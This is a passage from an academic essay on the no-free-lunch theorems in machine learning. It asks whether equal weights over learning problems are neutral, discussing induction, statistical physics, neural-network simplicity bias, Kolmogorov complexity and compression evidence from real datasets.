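White (2015), in *The Problem of the Problem of Induction*, also tries to defend induction using equal weights. Sceptics argue that nobody could be justified in trusting inductive methods without relying on those very methods. White tries to avoid this circularity. His central claim is that far more possible sequences of events favour induction than frustrate it, which Schurz calls the "thesis of induction-friendliness".

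Barnett and Li (2018), in *Fool Me Once*, explain why this is tempting. White asks us to imagine being apprentice demons who must design a sequence of zeros and ones to fool an inductive reasoner. A constant or alternating sequence fails because the reasoner soon spots the pattern. A sequence with no apparent pattern also fails, because a reasoner who sees no pattern makes no prediction. The demon has to build up a pattern and then break it, repeatedly, without the breaks themselves forming a pattern. Such sequences seem rare, so if all sequences are equally likely, induction should be right more often than wrong.

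But the same argument would show that induction can beat a fair roulette wheel, so the argument must have a flaw. If a wheel is half red and half black, all sequences of colors are equally likely, and past spins don't help in betting on the next one.

We can find the mistake using just the three breakfasts. A cautious inductive learner predicts the more common outcome so far and abstains if there is a tie, as on the first morning. A second learner abstains on the same mornings but otherwise predicts the less common outcome. A right prediction earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and an abstention earns half a point, the same as a random guess would on average.

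| Histories | Points of the cautious inductive learner | Points of its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT, NNN | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| TTN, NNT | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TNT, TNN, NTN, NTT | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the eight histories | 1.5 | 1.5 |

White was right that the inductive learner sometimes does very well and never does very badly. It earns 2.5 points out of 3 in two histories and never fewer than 1. However, it is above average in only those two histories and below average in four, and the four small losses cancel the two large gains. Schurz reports the same pattern for sequences of ten events, where the cautious inductive method can have very high success rates but not very low ones, and the reverse is true of the opposite method.

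The relevant property of induction is that it makes fewer predictions after it has failed, which Barnett and Li call shyness. They show that shyness is not a sign of reliability by inventing a method called Fool Me Once, which keeps predicting the same outcome until it is wrong and then abstains forever. Let that outcome be N, and count +1 for a right prediction, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Fool Me Once scores −1 in each of the four histories that begin with T, 0 in each of the two that begin with NT, 1 in NNT and 3 in NNN. Its score is never below −1, but its total over all eight histories is still $-4+0+1+3=0$.

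A further difficulty for White's thesis is that "induction" is not a single method. On the sequence 010101 and so on, a learner that predicts the more common outcome so far, and 1 if there is a tie, is wrong every time, so a learner that always predicts the opposite is right every time. An inductive learner that looks for repeated blocks of two is also right every time, provided its first guess is the block 01. But it is wrong every time on 1001 repeated, which a learner that looks for repeated blocks of four would handle. Schurz therefore applies the no-free-lunch theorem to each method separately, and concludes that no inductive method has the advantage White needs, not even one that searches for patterns of several lengths and chooses among them.

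One version of the thesis remains open, namely that more sequences are friendly to *at least one* block-based inductive method than to at least one of the corresponding opposite methods. Schurz conjectures that this is false but has no proof. He notes that even if it were true, it would not help White much, because no single method succeeds on every sequence on which some inductive method does.

I don't think this shows that indifference always counts against induction. White's argument fails because it gives equal weights to sequences, and under the frequency-uniform prior an inductive learner does have an advantage. But White would then need a reason to give equal weights to frequencies instead. Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) proposes one based on explanatory priority, roughly that equal weights belong to whatever explains the rest. If a fixed chance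 explains why bowls are tasty as often as they are, the possible values of that chance get equal weights first, and Laplace's rule follows. Smithson, replying in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, argues that the principle of indifference, if anything, supports the sceptic. Huemer's proposal also requires an assumption about what explains what. In the oatmeal case, it assumes that something stable lies behind all the breakfasts, which a sceptic about induction would hardly grant.

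Schurz sees no objective answer to which prior is more natural. He thinks all priors are subjective and biased in some respect.

### Can physics settle the choice?

Wolpert defends the state-uniform choice with an argument from statistical physics, which explains the behaviour of large systems, such as gases and magnets, from that of their many small parts. One of its basic tools, the microcanonical ensemble, gives the same probability to every detailed state that a system with a given energy can be in. Wolpert's example is a set of spins, tiny magnets that each point up or down. Equal weights over the joint states of the spins make some frequencies of up spins much more probable than others.

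With 100 spins and equal weights over all $2^{100}$ joint states, the probability that between 40 and 60 spins point up is about 96%. With equal weights over the 101 possible numbers of up spins, it is only $21/101$, or about 21%. As the number of spins grows, the state-uniform prior puts nearly all its weight on frequencies very close to one half. Wolpert notes that ordinary thermodynamics depends on this concentration, and that the maximum entropy method, which infers a probability distribution from known averages, also relies on equal weights over detailed patterns. He concludes that thousands of experiments contradict the frequency-uniform prior.

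Schurz replies that he never proposed that prior. He attributes it to followers of Laplace, and says that his own approach, which combines the predictions of several methods, does not depend on any particular prior. He also thinks the physics is irrelevant, because followers of Laplace use their prior to express a belief, whereas the distribution of spins in a magnet is a physical fact.

Even setting aside Schurz's proposal, it is hard to see how experiments could support an a priori weighting. If past experiments count in favour of a theory, they must affect what we expect from the next one. Suppose each experiment either agrees with the theory or does not, and we give every possible sequence of results equal weight. Then the next experiment agrees with probability 1/2, even after ten thousand successes. So anyone who takes those successes as support for statistical physics is not using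 a state-uniform prior over experimental results.

Wolpert's examples show that equal weights over detailed states are a very good assumption for some physical systems. But physicists know a lot about those systems, including their energy, and the assumption's success there does not tell us how to weight learning problems in general. Some learning problems involve systems very different from a gas, such as a cook who makes oatmeal the same way every morning. Wolpert himself says in the same passage that he does not think people ought to adopt one particular prior. His argument works better as an objection to treating the frequency-uniform prior as correct everywhere than as a defence of the state-uniform one.

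### Equal weights inside a neural network

Neural networks are a modern example of the same ambiguity. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute a function from inputs to labels. We can give equal weight to each setting or to each function, and the results differ because many settings compute the same function.

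A toy model with two parameters shows how this happens. The parameters $u$ and $v$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the input $x$ is 1 for a hot bowl and −1 for a cold one. The model predicts "tasty" if $u \cdot v \cdot x$ is greater than 0, and "not tasty" otherwise. In five of the nine parameter settings, $u$ or $v$ is 0, so the model always predicts "not tasty". Two settings predict "tasty" for hot bowls only, and two for cold bowls only. Equal weights over the settings therefore give these three functions weights of 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. The fourth possible function, which always predicts "tasty", gets no weight.

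The constant function gets so much weight because, once $u$ is 0, the value of $v$ no longer matters. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved that the same redundancy favours simple functions in realistic types of network. Take a network with 7 inputs, one layer of 40 units, a single output and no constant (bias) terms. It has $7\cdot40 + 40 = 320$ parameters. Suppose a network with only 2 units computes the true labels. The larger network computes the same function if the 14 parameters leading into two of its units and the 2 leading out of them have the right values, and the 38 leading out of its other units are 0. The remaining 266 can have any values, because they lead into units that don't affect the output. If each parameter has $Q$ possible values, at least $Q^{266}$ settings therefore compute this function.

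Buzaglo and colleagues then considered a learner that draws settings at random, with equal weights, until it finds one that fits all the training data. They showed that the number of examples it needs grows roughly with $-\log \tilde p$, where $\tilde p$ is the probability that a random setting computes the true function. Functions that a small network can compute have a relatively high $\tilde p$, so this learner needs few examples to learn them, even if its own network is large.

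Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how unequal the weights are. Their networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. The researchers drew $10^8$ random parameter settings from a bell curve and recorded which function each one computed. Because they used a bell curve, whose width they varied from 1 to 8, the weights over settings were not exactly equal.

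Simple functions were far more likely than complex ones. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in $10^8$ draws would have been less than 1 in $10^{22}$. The bias was weaker with a width of 8 than with a width of 1, but even at a width of 8, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. With a width of 1, the network gave roughly the same probability to every *level* of complexity, as measured by a standard compression method, which resembles the frequency-uniform prior. There are far more complex functions than simple ones, so when every level gets the same probability, each complex function gets very little.

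The team also trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. They compared the networks with a learner that picked at random, with equal weights, from the roughly $2\times10^{19}$ functions that fitted the training data. That learner did no better than chance, as one would expect from the equal-average theorem. The network with a width of 1 did clearly better than the one with a width of 8 on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones. Mingard and colleagues note that all three learners would do equally badly on average over all possible targets.

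These experiments concern the weights that a learner brings to a problem. They do not contradict the theorem or show that simple functions are more often true, and other evidence has to establish whether the weights suit the world. They do show that calling a choice uniform means little, because someone who sets every parameter at random to avoid favouring anything still ends up with a very strong preference among functions.

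### Infinitely many problems

So far the number of possibilities has been finite, so "equal weights" had a clear meaning once we had chosen how to divide them up. With infinitely many possibilities, it may not have one. Suppose the possible targets form an endless list (first, second, third and so on). The weights in a probability distribution must add up to 1, but equal weights on this list add up to infinity if they are positive and to 0 if they are all 0. Every prior on such a list must therefore favour some targets over others.

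A quantity that varies continuously between two limits can have a uniform distribution, but as with the cube factory, the result depends on which quantity is made uniform. For targets that involve chance, Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard a uniform distribution over each input's probability $p$ as natural, because $p$ is also the average outcome for that input. But if all values of $p^2$ were equally likely instead, the average value of $p$ would be 2/3, and a learner that always answered "tasty" would have an average error of 1/3. One could also describe the same chance by its odds, $p/(1-p)$, which range from 0 to infinity, and there is no uniform distribution over that range. The theorem survives some of these changes, since for two labels it needs only an average $p$ of 1/2 for each input, whatever the values of $p$ for the other inputs. It can fail under a change that treats "tasty" and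 "not tasty" differently.

Another problem is that the state-uniform and frequency-uniform priors both give every endless sequence of outcomes probability 0. Under the state-uniform prior, the probability halves with every further outcome. Under the frequency-uniform prior, even a sequence of nothing but tasty bowls has probability 0, because the probability $1/(m+1)$ that the first $m$ bowls are all tasty shrinks to 0 as $m$ grows. Requiring all endless sequences to have the same probability therefore doesn't distinguish the two priors. To define the state-uniform prior, one has to require instead that all *beginnings* of the same length are equally likely, as they are for flips of a fair coin.

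The two priors still imply very different long-run frequencies. Under the frequency-uniform prior, the probability that the long-run share of tasty bowls is between 0.4 and 0.6 is 20%. Under the state-uniform prior, it is 100%, and all of it is on a share of exactly one half, which is why Schurz calls this prior "extremely biased" about long-run frequencies.

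## What the uniform distribution assumes about the world

Someone who gives every sequence of breakfasts the same weight never changes their expectations for the next breakfast, whatever the earlier ones were. Critics of the equal-average theorem take this as a sign that using equal weights means assuming there is nothing to learn, rather than expressing ignorance. On their view, all learners do equally badly because of that assumption.

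### A random universe

Rao, Gordon and Spears made this objection in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, which rebuilds Schaffer's conservation law from its parts. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, the reconstruction reduces the law to a statement about a single unseen input. Whatever label a learner gives that input, its error trivially averages 1/2 over the input's two possible labels. Rao and colleagues conclude that the uniform distribution is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

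Rao and colleagues proposed measuring expected performance instead, which weights each target by the probability that it occurs. On this measure, learners are sure to tie only if the universe has certain symmetries, and the researchers see no a priori reason to believe that it does.

The uniform average includes every possible target, and it gives each orderly one, such as the target on which every bowl is tasty, the same weight as any disorderly one. The proof pairs each target that continues a pattern with an equally weighted one that breaks it at the next input, so the data never make one more likely than the other.

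The assumption is even easier to see when targets involve chance. Averaging uniformly over each input's probability of being tasty has the same effect as facing a single target on which every label is a fair coin flip. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that, with the uniform distribution built in, only one learning problem is left, and all learners are equally good at it. Wolpert was aware of this, and in another of his 1996 papers he traced his results to fully random labels on unseen inputs, much as Rao and colleagues had done.

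### Independence does the work

The uniform distribution gives each label a probability of 1/2, which is not a problem by itself.

Suppose there are only two bowls, one hot and one cold. A learner tastes the hot bowl and predicts whether the cold one is tasty. The table compares three learners under three priors, where TN means the hot bowl is tasty and the cold one is not.

| Weights of TT, TN, NT, NN | Error of "same as the hot bowl" | Error of "opposite of the hot bowl" | Error of "always tasty" |
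|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.2 |

Under the first two priors, each bowl is tasty with probability 1/2, but under the second the bowls tend to match, so tasting one gives information about the other. Under the third prior, each bowl is tasty with probability 0.8, independently of the other, so the best learner ignores the result of tasting the hot bowl. Learners still differ in performance under this prior, but only because "tasty" is the better guess even before any tasting.

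Learning is impossible under the uniform distribution because the labels are independent, meaning that the label of one input gives no information about the label of another. The probability of 1/2 only removes the advantage that a lucky fixed guess would otherwise have. The frequency-uniform prior also gives each single breakfast a probability of 1/2, but its breakfasts depend on each other, so Laplace's rule can learn from them.

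A defender of equal weights could reply that independence is what ignorance looks like. If nobody knows of a connection between hot and cold bowls, why assume one? But not knowing of a connection is different from being sure that there is none. Suppose someone can't decide whether each morning's bowl tends to match the last one or to differ from it. They give equal weight to two hypotheses, that it matches with probability 0.8 and that it matches with probability 0.2. After one tasty bowl, they expect the second to be tasty with probability 1/2, as under the uniform distribution. If the second is tasty too, the hypothesis that bowls match now has a weight of 0.8, and the third bowl is tasty with probability

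$$0.8\cdot0.8 + 0.2\cdot0.2 = 0.68.$$

Under the uniform distribution, the probability would still be 1/2. Ignorance about a connection therefore resembles independence only until there are relevant data. Someone who keeps answering 1/2 regardless of the data is reasoning as if they knew that no connection exists.

### Almost no target has a short description

We can also see what equal weights assume by counting the targets that follow a rule simpler than a list of their labels. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs an object $x$. A string of a million T's has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is usually not much shorter than one that contains the whole list.

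The choice of language matters little for long strings, because switching languages changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No general procedure can compute $K(x)$, but the length of any program that outputs $x$ is an upper bound.

Short programs are scarce, so most strings can't have one. There are $2^j$ strings of $j$ bits, and a program is itself a string of bits. The number of programs with at most $n-k$ bits is therefore at most

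$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-k} = 2^{n-k+1} - 1.$$

There are fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of $n-k$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one string. These programs can therefore produce less than a fraction $2^{n-k+1}/2^n = 2^{1-k}$ of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$. So if someone picks a million-bit string uniformly at random, the chance that it can be shortened by even 21 bits ($k = 21$) is less than one in a million.

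If the inputs are in a fixed order, a target with two possible labels can be written as a binary string. Nearly all binary strings of a given length have no description much shorter than the string itself, so a uniform distribution over targets puts nearly all its weight on targets that can't be described much more briefly than by listing all their labels.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, derived their own no-free-lunch theorem from this. Their classifiers assign a probability to each possible label. A classifier's score is its cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the true label, so lower scores are better. With $C$ possible labels, a classifier that treats them all as equally likely scores $\ln C$.

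The proof uses the fact that a good classifier is also a good way to compress labels. A standard coding method stores a label in about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so labels that the classifier expected take little room. Someone who has the inputs can then recover all $n$ labels from this code and the program for the classifier $p$, which takes $K(p)$ bits plus a small amount to separate the two parts. But by the counting argument, labels drawn uniformly are almost never compressible. The classifier can't have been much good, then, unless its own program was very long. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the labels, every classifier satisfies

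$$\mathrm{CE}(p) \;\ge\; \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2\tfrac1\delta + c\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(p)$ is its cross-entropy and $c$ is a small constant.

Suppose there are a hundred million inputs, each with one of two labels, and a classifier whose program is a million bits long. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the bracket is slightly more than a million, or about 1% of $n$. Chance corresponds to 1 bit per label, and no classifier of that size can get below about 0.99, so it can label at most about 56% of the inputs correctly. With ten billion inputs, the limit falls to about 50.6%.

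The equal-average theorem scores a classifier only on data outside the training set, whereas Goldblum and colleagues score it on labels it may have trained on. A model of bounded size cannot fit those labels once there are enough of them, whatever the training method. A model large enough to store every label can fit them all, so the bound excludes nothing for that model. The result holds for nearly every set of uniformly drawn labels, so a few bad cases in an average cannot explain it.

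Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the uniform assumption "subtly selects high complexity incompressible data". The mathematics supports this for uniformly distributed labels. Whether the data people want to learn from are different is an empirical question.

### Endless sequences

Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a related point by Schurz, that the state-uniform prior gives probability 1 to the set of infinite sequences that are incomputable and have a limiting frequency of 1/2. A sequence is incomputable if no program could print its outcomes one after another. All programs can be put in a single infinite list, so the computable sequences can be too. Each of them has probability 0, so their total probability is also 0. In Schurz's view, those who use this prior are "a priori certain that the world is irregular".

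Learning can still be possible when a sequence is incomputable or has a limiting frequency of 1/2. By the same argument, the sequence is also incomputable with probability 1 under the frequency-uniform prior, yet a learner can do well under that prior. If a cook's bowls are tasty nine times in ten, in random order, no program will print their exact sequence, but predicting "tasty" every time is wrong only one time in ten. And TNTNTN repeated forever has a limiting frequency of 1/2 but is easy to predict.

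The scorecards from the three breakfasts provide a better argument. Under the state-uniform prior, every scorecard of a given length is equally likely, whichever learner produced it, so a learner's hits and misses behave like flips of a fair coin. With probability 1, any given learner is therefore wrong exactly half the time in the long run. Schurz stresses that intelligent prediction can succeed on uncountably many sequences, and that the state-uniform prior gives these sequences a total probability of zero. The probability is indeed zero, at least for any one method fixed in advance, and this is a very strong assumption to make about the world without evidence.

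### Which other priors keep the tie

One possible reply to the objection is that, as Giraud-Carrier and Provost observed, the theorem doesn't need a uniform distribution. Learners also tie under some other priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that these priors must keep a certain symmetry, so the results may still reflect only weights that work against induction.

Suppose there are two possible labels and the training data contain $n$ inputs. A prior gives all learners the same average error, for every choice of training inputs and every unseen input, if and only if it makes the labels of any $n+1$ inputs behave like independent flips of a fair coin.

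To see why, suppose that after some possible training data an unseen input were more likely to be T than N. A learner that answers T there would beat one that answers N there and agrees with it everywhere else. Learners therefore tie only if both labels are equally likely after any possible training data. This means that switching one label among any $n+1$ inputs must leave the probability of the combination of labels unchanged. Since switching labels one at a time can turn any combination into any other, all $2^{n+1}$ combinations must have the same probability.

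The earlier prior that requires an even number of tasty bowls among eight kinds meets this condition for up to six training examples. Learners tie up to that point even though the world follows a strict rule, because the rule doesn't help predict whether a bowl is tasty until the other seven are known. So a tie on small amounts of data does not show that there is nothing to learn.

For all learning algorithms to perform equally well on average, whatever the amount of training data, as long as at least one input is unseen, every combination of labels must be equally likely. If each input has a fixed label, only the uniform prior meets this condition. If labels are random, different priors over the label probabilities can meet it, provided the labels behave like independent fair coin flips.

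The reply is correct that learning algorithms can also tie on average under non-uniform priors. But this doesn't answer the objection, because under every such prior, the two possible labels for an unseen input are still equally likely given the training data.

### Search is more forgiving

The counterpart theorem for optimisation holds under a wider class of priors. In optimisation, a search algorithm looks up a function's value at one input after another, never repeating an input, and its score depends only on the values it finds. Christopher Schumacher and colleagues showed that, with equal weights on a set of functions, all search algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any member's values among the inputs always gives another function in the set.

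Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, gave an exact condition for any prior, uniform or not. After any observations, a given value must be equally probable at every unseen input. The observations may change that probability, but they must change it equally for all unseen inputs.

Closure under permutation is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose exactly one of three bowls is tasty (T) and the other two are not (N). The targets TNN, NTN and NNT, weighted equally, form a set that is closed under permutation. Finding the tasty bowl takes two tries on average, whatever the order of search. But a learner that tastes one bowl and answers N for the other two has an average error of 1/3 on those two, against 2/3 for a learner that answers T. Searches also tie and learners differ under the frequency-uniform prior, which ignores the order of the inputs.

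The example also shows that a target can be compressible without having any structure that helps a search algorithm. If only one of a trillion bowls is tasty, a short program can describe the whole target by giving that bowl's position, but no search order is better than another. Streeter credits Schumacher with this observation about "needle-in-the-haystack" functions.

Streeter's condition has consequences that few people would accept for the problems they work on. Genetic algorithms, for example, search by combining and mutating strings of "genes", and each string has a fitness value. If the condition holds, two strings that share 98% of their genes are no more likely to have similar fitness than two that share 2%. And if someone samples a thousand strings from each of two families and finds an average fitness of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other, they must treat the difference as a coincidence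 and have no preference about which family to sample next.

Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint showed that sets closed under permutation are also rare. The eight kinds of bowl have 256 possible targets, which fall into nine groups by the number of tasty kinds. A closed set must contain each group entirely or not at all, so $2^9 - 1 = 511$ of the roughly $10^{77}$ non-empty sets of targets are closed.

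That number is less persuasive than it looks, because it gives every set of targets equal weight. Someone who rejects equal weights for targets and for priors over targets has little reason to accept them for sets of targets.

Another result of Igel and Toussaint, which Streeter also reports, avoids this difficulty. They showed that the theorem fails for the set of all functions less steep than the steepest possible one, meaning that neighbouring inputs never have the highest and lowest possible values. If a function in this set takes both values, some rearrangement would put them next to each other, and that rearrangement is not in the set. So the modest assumption that values do not jump from one extreme to the other between neighbours is enough for algorithms to differ in average performance.

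### An uneven distribution of inputs

A more recent theorem, from Suzuki and Wang's *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), seems at first to extend the no-free-lunch results to non-uniform distributions. It uses Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The exponential of this entropy is roughly an effective number of inputs. This number is 100 if a hundred kinds of bowl are equally common, but it can be close to 1 if nearly all bowls are of one kind.

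Suzuki and Wang show that with two labels and at most $n_0$ training examples, every learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 for some target and some input distribution whose effective number is at most $2n_0$. The proof picks $2n_0$ inputs, makes them equally likely, and applies the existence theorem. At least half of these inputs are missing from the training data, and for some target, the learner is wrong on those at least half the time on average.

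The distribution here is over inputs, not learning problems. The theorem shows only that every learner has a bad case, not that all learners perform equally well. It gives a useful lower bound on the data needed in the worst case, but it doesn't make equal weights over problems any more plausible.

### Hume or Goodman?

Machine-learning researchers, including Wolpert, often connect the theorems with Hume's problem of induction. *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc, 2018) argues that the theorems instead formalise the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction".

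Goodman invented the word "grue". In a simplified version of his definition, a thing is grue if someone has examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first predicts that the remaining emeralds are green and the second predicts that they are blue. Hume asked what justifies expecting a pattern to continue. Goodman's riddle is how we know which patterns to extend to new cases, even if we grant that patterns do continue.

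Lauc points out that the proof of the equal-average theorem uses the same construction. It pairs every target that a learner predicts well with another that has the same labels on the training data and the opposite labels everywhere else. After six bad bowls, for example, "no bowl is tasty" is paired with "a bowl is tasty unless it is one of these six". He takes the theorem to show that we can learn too much from data, since they support every continuation.

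He concedes that Goodman gave one example, whereas the theorem covers all learners and all targets, so he restates Goodman's riddle as an average over languages, meaning ways of dividing the world into concepts. If the languages are unrestricted or closed under permutation, any inductive strategy is right half the time on average.

The second of these conditions, closure under permutation, comes from the theory of search and isn't sufficient for learning. The set TNN, NTN and NNT is closed under permutation, but after a tasty first bowl only TNN remains, and switching its two unseen labels gives TTT, which is not in the set. The construction requires a set that is closed under switching the unseen labels.

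Lauc seems right about the proof, but the uniform average assumes more than Hume or Goodman did. Hume argued that we have no reason to expect the future to resemble the past, which doesn't imply that it will do so exactly half the time. Goodman did not treat "green" and "grue" as equals. He thought "green" was the better basis for prediction because people had used it in so many successful predictions, which he called entrenchment. His riddle provides the twin and the conclusion that every learner needs an inductive bias, but the uniform average adds the assumption that both twins have equal weight.

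### Neutral between learners or neutral about the world

A prior is neutral between learners if they all have the same average error under it, however much data they see. By the argument about switching labels, this happens only if no observation ever makes one label of an unseen input more likely than the other. But a prior that is neutral about the world would at least have to leave open whether observations are informative, so no prior can be neutral in both senses. If a prior allows some possible observation to make one label of an unseen input more likely, a learner that predicts that label has a lower average error than one that predicts the other.

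No prior can be neutral both between learners and about whether there is anything to learn. Using equal weights to avoid favouring any learner means assuming that there is nothing to learn. This doesn't prove that the world isn't random, and the alternatives aren't neutral about the world either, since a prior that makes learning possible must favour some patterns over others.

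## Evidence that real learning problems share structure

If a prior must favour some patterns to make learning possible, it makes sense to check which patterns occur in the problems people actually meet. Giving all problems equal weight then amounts to a factual claim about those problems, which evidence can count against.

### The weak and the strong assumption

Giraud-Carrier and Provost distinguish a weak and a strong assumption of machine learning. The weak assumption is that learning problems do not all come up equally often. The strong assumption is that we also know, explicitly or implicitly, how often different problems come up, "at least to a useful approximation" (quoted in Sterkenburg and Grünwald).

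Hardly anyone rejects the weak assumption that learning problems should have unequal weights, but this isn't enough to favour one learner over another. That requires at least a rough version of the strong assumption, which specifies which problems get more weight.

Giraud-Carrier's tutorial *Metalearning* (2008) describes two ways to use the idea that real learning problems share structure. A designer can build an algorithm for the tasks she cares about and assume that those are the tasks that will come up. Or researchers can record how various learners did on many past tasks and estimate the distribution of tasks from those records. The second approach is a form of metalearning, which means learning from earlier applications of learning. Giraud-Carrier thinks it rests on more natural assumptions, but he admits that there are few documented real-world tasks to learn from and that nobody has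 characterised what "real-life" tasks are like.

The tutorial also reports experiments on tasks with three yes-or-no features, like the eight kinds of bowl. Seven of the 26 algorithms tested together did better than chance on as many tasks as all 26 did, and there were only nine tasks on which no algorithm beat chance. So nearly every target in this small space suits some available learner, and it would be very useful to know which targets tend to come up.

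In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) go further and call it absurd to assume, in any real-world situation, that all observations are equally possible at every point. They point out that general learning would then be futile, which contradicts our experience. Most people will agree, but everyday experience doesn't show how far the distribution of real problems is from uniform, or in which direction.

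### Compressing labels

Goldblum and colleagues tried to measure shared structure in real learning problems by looking for short descriptions of the labels in real datasets. They looked for these because uniformly drawn labels almost never have a short description.

Suppose two people have the same $n$ photographs, and one wants to send the other the labels. She can send the list, which takes $n\log_2 C$ bits if there are $C$ classes. Or she can train a neural network on the labels and send a compressed copy of it, the code for running it, and the information needed to correct its mistakes. As in their theorem, this correction takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits for a label to which the network gave probability $q$. She has compressed the labels if the network, code and corrections together take fewer bits than the list.

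Goldblum and colleagues used tables from OpenML, a public repository, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. They removed rows until all classes in a table were equally common. Otherwise, they could have compressed a table in which 95% of flights were on time without learning anything about flights. They then trained a network with two inner layers of 192 units. To keep its description short, they adjusted only 250 to 2,000 numbers during training, rounded them, and compressed the code to about 2.5 kilobytes. For most tables, the total was well below the length of the list of classes.

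They also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. For these they used a nine-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 2,000 to 5,000 adjustable numbers.

If the labels had been drawn uniformly at random, this would have been next to impossible. By the counting argument for short programs, the chance of saving $m$ or more bits would have been at most $2^{2-m}$, which is less than one in a billion for 32 bits. The bound covers all programs at once, so it holds no matter how many networks the researchers tried before they found a good one.

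A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 shows the scale. The dataset has 60,000 photographs in ten classes, so listing the labels takes $60{,}000\cdot\log_2 10$, or about 199,000 bits. Suppose a network always gives its top class a probability of 60%, divides the rest equally among the other nine, and is right about the top class 60% of the time, which is a modest score for this dataset. Encoding the labels with these probabilities takes about 2.24 bits each on average, or 134,000 bits. If the network and its code take another 40,000, the total is 174,000 bits, a saving of about 25,000. If labels were drawn uniformly at random, the chance of such a saving would be less than 1 in $10^{7500}$.

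Goldblum and colleagues report an even smaller probability for a collection of Amazon reviews. An ordinary file compressor reduced the text to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 after they had shuffled it, and they put the chance of compressing uniformly random data this much at less than 1 in $10^{1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$. But that probability is for the text of the reviews, not their labels. The equal-average theorem assumes equal weights only over the ways of labelling inputs, so the much smaller compression of the labels is better evidence against that assumption.

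These compression results show that the process that produced the labels was nothing like a series of coin flips. But they are not evidence about photographs outside the collection, because a target that labels these 60,000 photographs sensibly and all others at random would have allowed exactly the same compression.

### Do different problems share the same structure?

Each of these datasets could still have its own structure, in which case a learner that suits one might be useless for another. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested a network on data it was not designed for.

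A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. This makes sense if neighbouring pixels are related and a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. A table of airline delays has no such spatial structure. The researchers nevertheless turned the rows of such tables into pictures, with a pixel for each feature, and trained a small convolutional network on them. It performed well on subjects as different as airline delays and online clicks.

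They explain most of this performance with a known theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training examples,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R(h)$ is the trained network $h$'s error rate on its $n$ training examples, $R(h)$ is its error rate on fresh examples from the same source, and $K_p(h)$ is the length in bits of its shortest self-contained description. If a network can be described in 20,000 bits and $\delta$ is 1%, then with a million training examples its error rate on fresh examples is at most 8.3 percentage points higher than on the training data. With ten thousand examples the margin is 83 points, which is too large to be useful. On the tables, the bound came close to the error the researchers measured.

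This doesn't contradict the equal-average theorem, because the bound holds for every target, including one with random labels. But on random labels, a network with a short description would get about half of a large training set wrong, so the bound would guarantee nothing better than guessing. Such networks did fit the training data, and that is evidence about the world. The bound also holds only if the fresh examples come from the same source as the training data, which is itself an assumption about the world.

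The bound also doesn't show that simplicity as such leads to good predictions. Its general form replaces $K_p(h)\ln 2$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P$ can be any set of weights that someone fixes before seeing the data. If $P$ gave high weights to a thousand bizarre functions, the same guarantee would hold for them, but they would fit the training data only if the function that generated it resembled one of them.

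Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, make a related objection to recent explanations of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Classical theorems show that training error predicts later error better when the learner chooses from a simple *class* of models. Many recent accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the single model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this second kind of simplicity to good predictions, so the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption. If they are right, the results on the tables are better read as evidence that this assumption held for those tables than as an application of a general principle.

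Larger models provide more of this evidence. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bounds of this kind now give informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters, provided the models have a prior preference for some solutions over others. He calls these preferences soft inductive biases because they make some solutions less likely without ruling them out.

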